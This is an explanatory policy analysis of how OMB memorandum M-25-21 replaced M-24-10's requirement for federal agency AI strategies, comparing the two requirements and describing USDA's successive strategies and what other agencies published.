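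Tobin-Miyaji's main complaint was that almost none of the plans discussed specific uses of AI. The Social Security Administration's plan did not mention Insight, a tool that alerts staff to possible problems in disability decisions. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20 percent of respondents who used Insight reported problems with the accuracy of its alerts. A strategy would have partly answered Tobin-Miyaji's criticism, because it had to identify the agency's most important AI uses. Her examples suggest that the strategies could have been useful to outside critics if agencies had published more of them.

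In March 2025, about three weeks before the strategies were due, the ACLU (2025) and other advocacy groups wrote to OMB asking it to preserve key safeguards as it revised M-24-10. According to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov't agency AI inventory*, the groups defended the AI use case inventories and the minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights and safety. This priority was sensible because a missing strategy carried no penalty. Debate about the strategies also had little time to develop, since OMB replaced the memorandum about twelve weeks after USDA's strategy became public.

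## How M-25-21 replaced the requirement, and what agencies published next

On January 20, his first day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked Executive Order 14110, part of the basis for M-24-10. M-24-10 stayed in force, so agencies still had to publish their strategies by March 28, 2025.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave OMB's director 60 days to revise M-24-10 "as necessary" to fit that aim. The deadline was March 24, four days before the strategies were due. Russell Vought, OMB's new director, signed M-25-21 on April 3, ten days late, and the White House (2025) announced it on April 7.

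### What agencies had to do in the meantime

Formally, agencies still had to produce the strategies M-24-10 required, because Trump had ordered the memorandum revised, not suspended. Executive Order 14179 told agency heads to suspend or rescind their own actions under Biden's order if these conflicted with the new policy, and to use any available exemptions until they had done so. But M-24-10 had no waiver for strategies, and changing the memorandum was OMB's job. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) similarly notes that revoking Biden's order did not address what agencies had already done under it.

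The eighth required element, on equity and civil rights, had become awkward to write, because an agency finishing its strategy in February would have been describing equity goals while President Trump dismantled the policies behind them. In Executive Order 14148, he had revoked two of Biden's orders on racial equity and told agency heads to end the "implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that M-24-10 had taken its definition of algorithmic discrimination from one of those orders.

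M-25-21 rescinded M-24-10, so agencies that had missed the March deadline no longer had to deliver the strategy it required. The new memorandum made no provision for strategies already published. It let agencies keep their Chief AI Officers and use existing governance bodies, but required every CFO Act agency to write a strategy using a template that OMB had yet to provide. Agencies could still reuse their earlier work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new memorandum refined what was already in place and gave agencies no reason to "throw everything out".

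### The two requirements compared

The new deadline was 180 days after April 3, or September 30, 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same date and lists 94 government-wide AI requirements in force that July. The basic purpose hardly changed, since a strategy still had to set out how the agency would remove barriers to responsible AI use and improve its AI maturity. The table compares the nine elements in M-24-10 with section 2(a) of M-25-21.

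| Element in M-24-10 | Equivalent in M-25-21 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Main uses | Uses with the most impact on mission, operations or services | Kept, with internal operations added |
| 2. Maturity assessment and goals | An assessment and a plan to reach the goals | Kept; the plan now includes most of the other elements |
| 3. Governance | No separate item | Gone from the strategy, though boards and inventories continue under other sections |
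| 4. Infrastructure | Infrastructure for development, testing, deployment and monitoring; capacity for innovation | Kept, with a new item on data quality and traceability |
| 5. Research capacity | Tools and capacity for the agency's own research | Kept, without the link to national research priorities |
| 6. Risk management | Operations, governance and infrastructure for managing risk | Kept, and extended to information security and privacy |
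| 7. Workforce | A plan to recruit, train and keep staff and spread basic AI knowledge | Plan kept; assessment of present staff and forecast of needs gone |
| 8. Diverse perspectives, equity and civil rights | None | Gone |
| 9. Investment priorities | A plan to "identify, track, and facilitate" investment or procurement | Kept in weaker form, without ranked areas or the budget process |

The removal of the eighth element is the clearest change, and Vought made similar cuts elsewhere. Chief AI Officers no longer had to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance, and officials responsible for equity lost their guaranteed place on the governance board, though civil rights officials kept theirs. M-25-21 also directs agencies to protect civil rights and to document possible effects on them for the riskiest uses of AI. But agencies no longer have to explain in their strategies how they will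 determine whether a particular use meets their civil rights commitments.

Several other changes made the requirement easier to satisfy. Some gaps in USDA's first strategy, such as the missing staff count and the unranked investments, would not count against it under M-25-21, but its thin account of AI maturity still would, because agencies must still assess their maturity.

Vought added a mandatory template and asked for strategies that the public could understand and that explained how AI investments benefit Americans, but he took the strategy off the Chief AI Officer's list of duties, so M-25-21 names no official responsible for writing it. Agencies still did not have to send their strategies to OMB or update them on any schedule.

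M-25-21 also merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment, and had to stop any use that did not comply.

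### USDA's second "first" strategy

USDA published a new strategy in September 2025, for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Brooke Rollins, the Secretary of Agriculture, introduced it as "USDA's first comprehensive strategy for artificial intelligence". Christopher Alvares called it "inaugural", although he had been the department's Chief AI Officer when it published its previous strategy less than a year before. The new strategy does not mention the previous one.

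USDA's two strategies have much in common. Four of the five goals kept nearly the same names, although governance moved from first to last and workforce readiness became first. The new strategy's 16 actions are divided among the goals in the same numbers as the first strategy's 16 objectives. Most of the subjects also match, including the AI Lab, shared investments, data terms in contracts, checks on generative AI in commercial software, and work with universities and companies. USDA probably condensed the earlier text, since the goals and actions now fit on one page.

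The fifth goal changed most, from "ethical, equitable and responsible use" to "trusted and scalable AI". The agency promised attention to bias in its first strategy, but the words "bias", "equity" and "civil rights" do not appear in the new one.

 

USDA's new strategy still covered risk management, but more briefly. The department planned to adopt NIST's risk framework, train staff in human oversight and monitor vendors. For any high-impact use of AI in its loan programs, it also promised the assessments and human oversight that M-25-21 requires. USDA could have kept a civil rights check in its strategy, since M-25-21 did not forbid one.

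USDA's stated purpose shifted from removing barriers to increasing adoption and efficiency. It now aimed to "lead in federal AI adoption" within two years, using AI to support employees without replacing them. The new strategy is also much more specific about uses than the first, which mostly named broad kinds of use. Seven focus areas, including wildfire prevention, fraud detection and loans, take up most of its pages. In one, USDA describes how beef packers already send in ribeye images for remote grading, and plans to extend AI across its grading programs from fiscal year 2026. In another, it says that none of its loan systems used AI and that people would continue to make the final loan decisions.

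USDA again assessed its maturity with MITRE's method, and this time it published a few findings. Lack of training was the main barrier, and only 15 percent of "stakeholders" enforced risk controls. The strategy still gives no overall rating or target, so readers cannot measure progress since the first one. The conclusion repeats the first strategy's promise that the mission areas would get their own strategies and plans "in the coming months".

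### What agencies published

In autumn 2025, FedScoop found about 14 strategies and 20 compliance plans across 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine of the 24 CFO Act agencies. Given the total number of strategies, at least ten CFO Act agencies had none that its reporters could find.

That is a weak result for a binding requirement, but a large improvement on the single confirmed strategy written for M-24-10. The template may have helped. The administration that set the deadline was also still in office when it arrived, which may have helped too. Part of the difference could also come from how the strategies were counted, because no one is known to have made a similar search in spring 2025.

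A government shutdown delayed some of the documents. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned it when FedScoop asked about theirs, and the Justice and Defense departments said they were working to post documents later. FedScoop's count also went out of date quickly. For example, FedScoop found only a strategy from USDA, but the department's compliance plan is dated October 2025.

HHS appears to have published a strategy in December 2025, followed by Veterans Affairs and Defense in January 2026. These three strategies would bring the total to about 17, unless FedScoop had already counted one of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appears to have revised its September 2025 strategy in 2026. No complete count of strategies from the 24 agencies is known.

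Section 2(a) of M-25-21 requires an AI strategy only from CFO Act agencies, so smaller agencies that published only a compliance plan had not missed a requirement. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, incorrectly writes that every federal agency had to publish both documents. Her concern about uneven capacity still applies to the larger agencies. She argues that leaving agencies to design their own procedures favors those with money and technical staff, and that some Chief AI Officers also have unrelated duties and little support.

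The compliance plans give some indication of whether agencies were removing the barriers the strategies were meant to address, and FedScoop found that those barriers had changed little since 2024. The Energy Department described its problems with data and infrastructure in almost the same words as the year before. The Transportation Department had made more progress. It had not identified specific barriers in 2024, but a maturity assessment had since found limited access to computing tools, data that was not ready for AI, and slow security and compliance processes. Its experience is a good argument for keeping the maturity assessment in the requirement.

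### Fundamental shift or continuity?

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on M-25-21 and a companion memorandum on buying AI claimed that the two memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", and contrasted their "forward-leaning" approach with the earlier "risk-averse" one. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Yet the fact sheet listed as an improvement that agencies would assess their AI maturity, which M-24-10 had already required.

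Brookings reached the opposite conclusion a month later, finding the continuity "more striking than the change". M-25-21 had kept Chief AI Officers, governance boards, inventories, impact assessments and waivers. Brookings understated the continuity by describing public disclosure of waivers as new, when M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish summaries of them.

Friedler and Selbst also found more continuity than change. The main exceptions were less attention to individual rights and harms and a much lower priority for equity and bias. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 and so has some stake in its legacy, but readers can check the comparison against the two texts. The continuity is partly due to several of the rules having begun under Trump, whose 2020 executive order on government AI set principles that neither he nor Biden revoked. The ACLU had argued in its March 2025 letter that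 Trump established the predecessors of the safeguards it wanted OMB to keep.

Neither Brookings nor Friedler and Selbst examined the strategy requirement closely, but its text mostly supports their reading. The same agencies had to publish a document with the same basic purpose, and seven of the nine elements remained in some form. Dropping the equity element was a real change of policy. The removal of the staff assessment and ranked investments is harder to interpret because OMB shortened the whole memorandum, and Friedler and Selbst note that it is often unclear whether a cut reflects policy or just an effort to be brief.

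Under M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI, agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them. The ACLU criticized this change but welcomed the continued testing, monitoring and appeals. Langevin adds that people can no longer opt out of some uses, and that limited pilot projects are now exempt from the full minimum practices. She also considers the new test for waivers more permissive, but FedScoop quotes the same test from the 2024 policy. According to Friedler and Selbst, OMB also removed election systems and many education uses from the list of AI presumed to carry high risk.

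The Leadership Conference's *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* was more critical. Its title is more accurate about the strategy requirement than about the rules for high-impact AI, which still require agencies to assess effects on civil rights.

Anex-Ries was more worried about whether agencies would follow the rules. In FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, he said the memorandum kept the core requirements "on paper" but it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented". His main example was the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, which had reportedly used AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs. M-25-21 lists firing decisions among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. An OMB spokeswoman did not immediately respond when FedScoop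 asked how the guidance would apply to the group.
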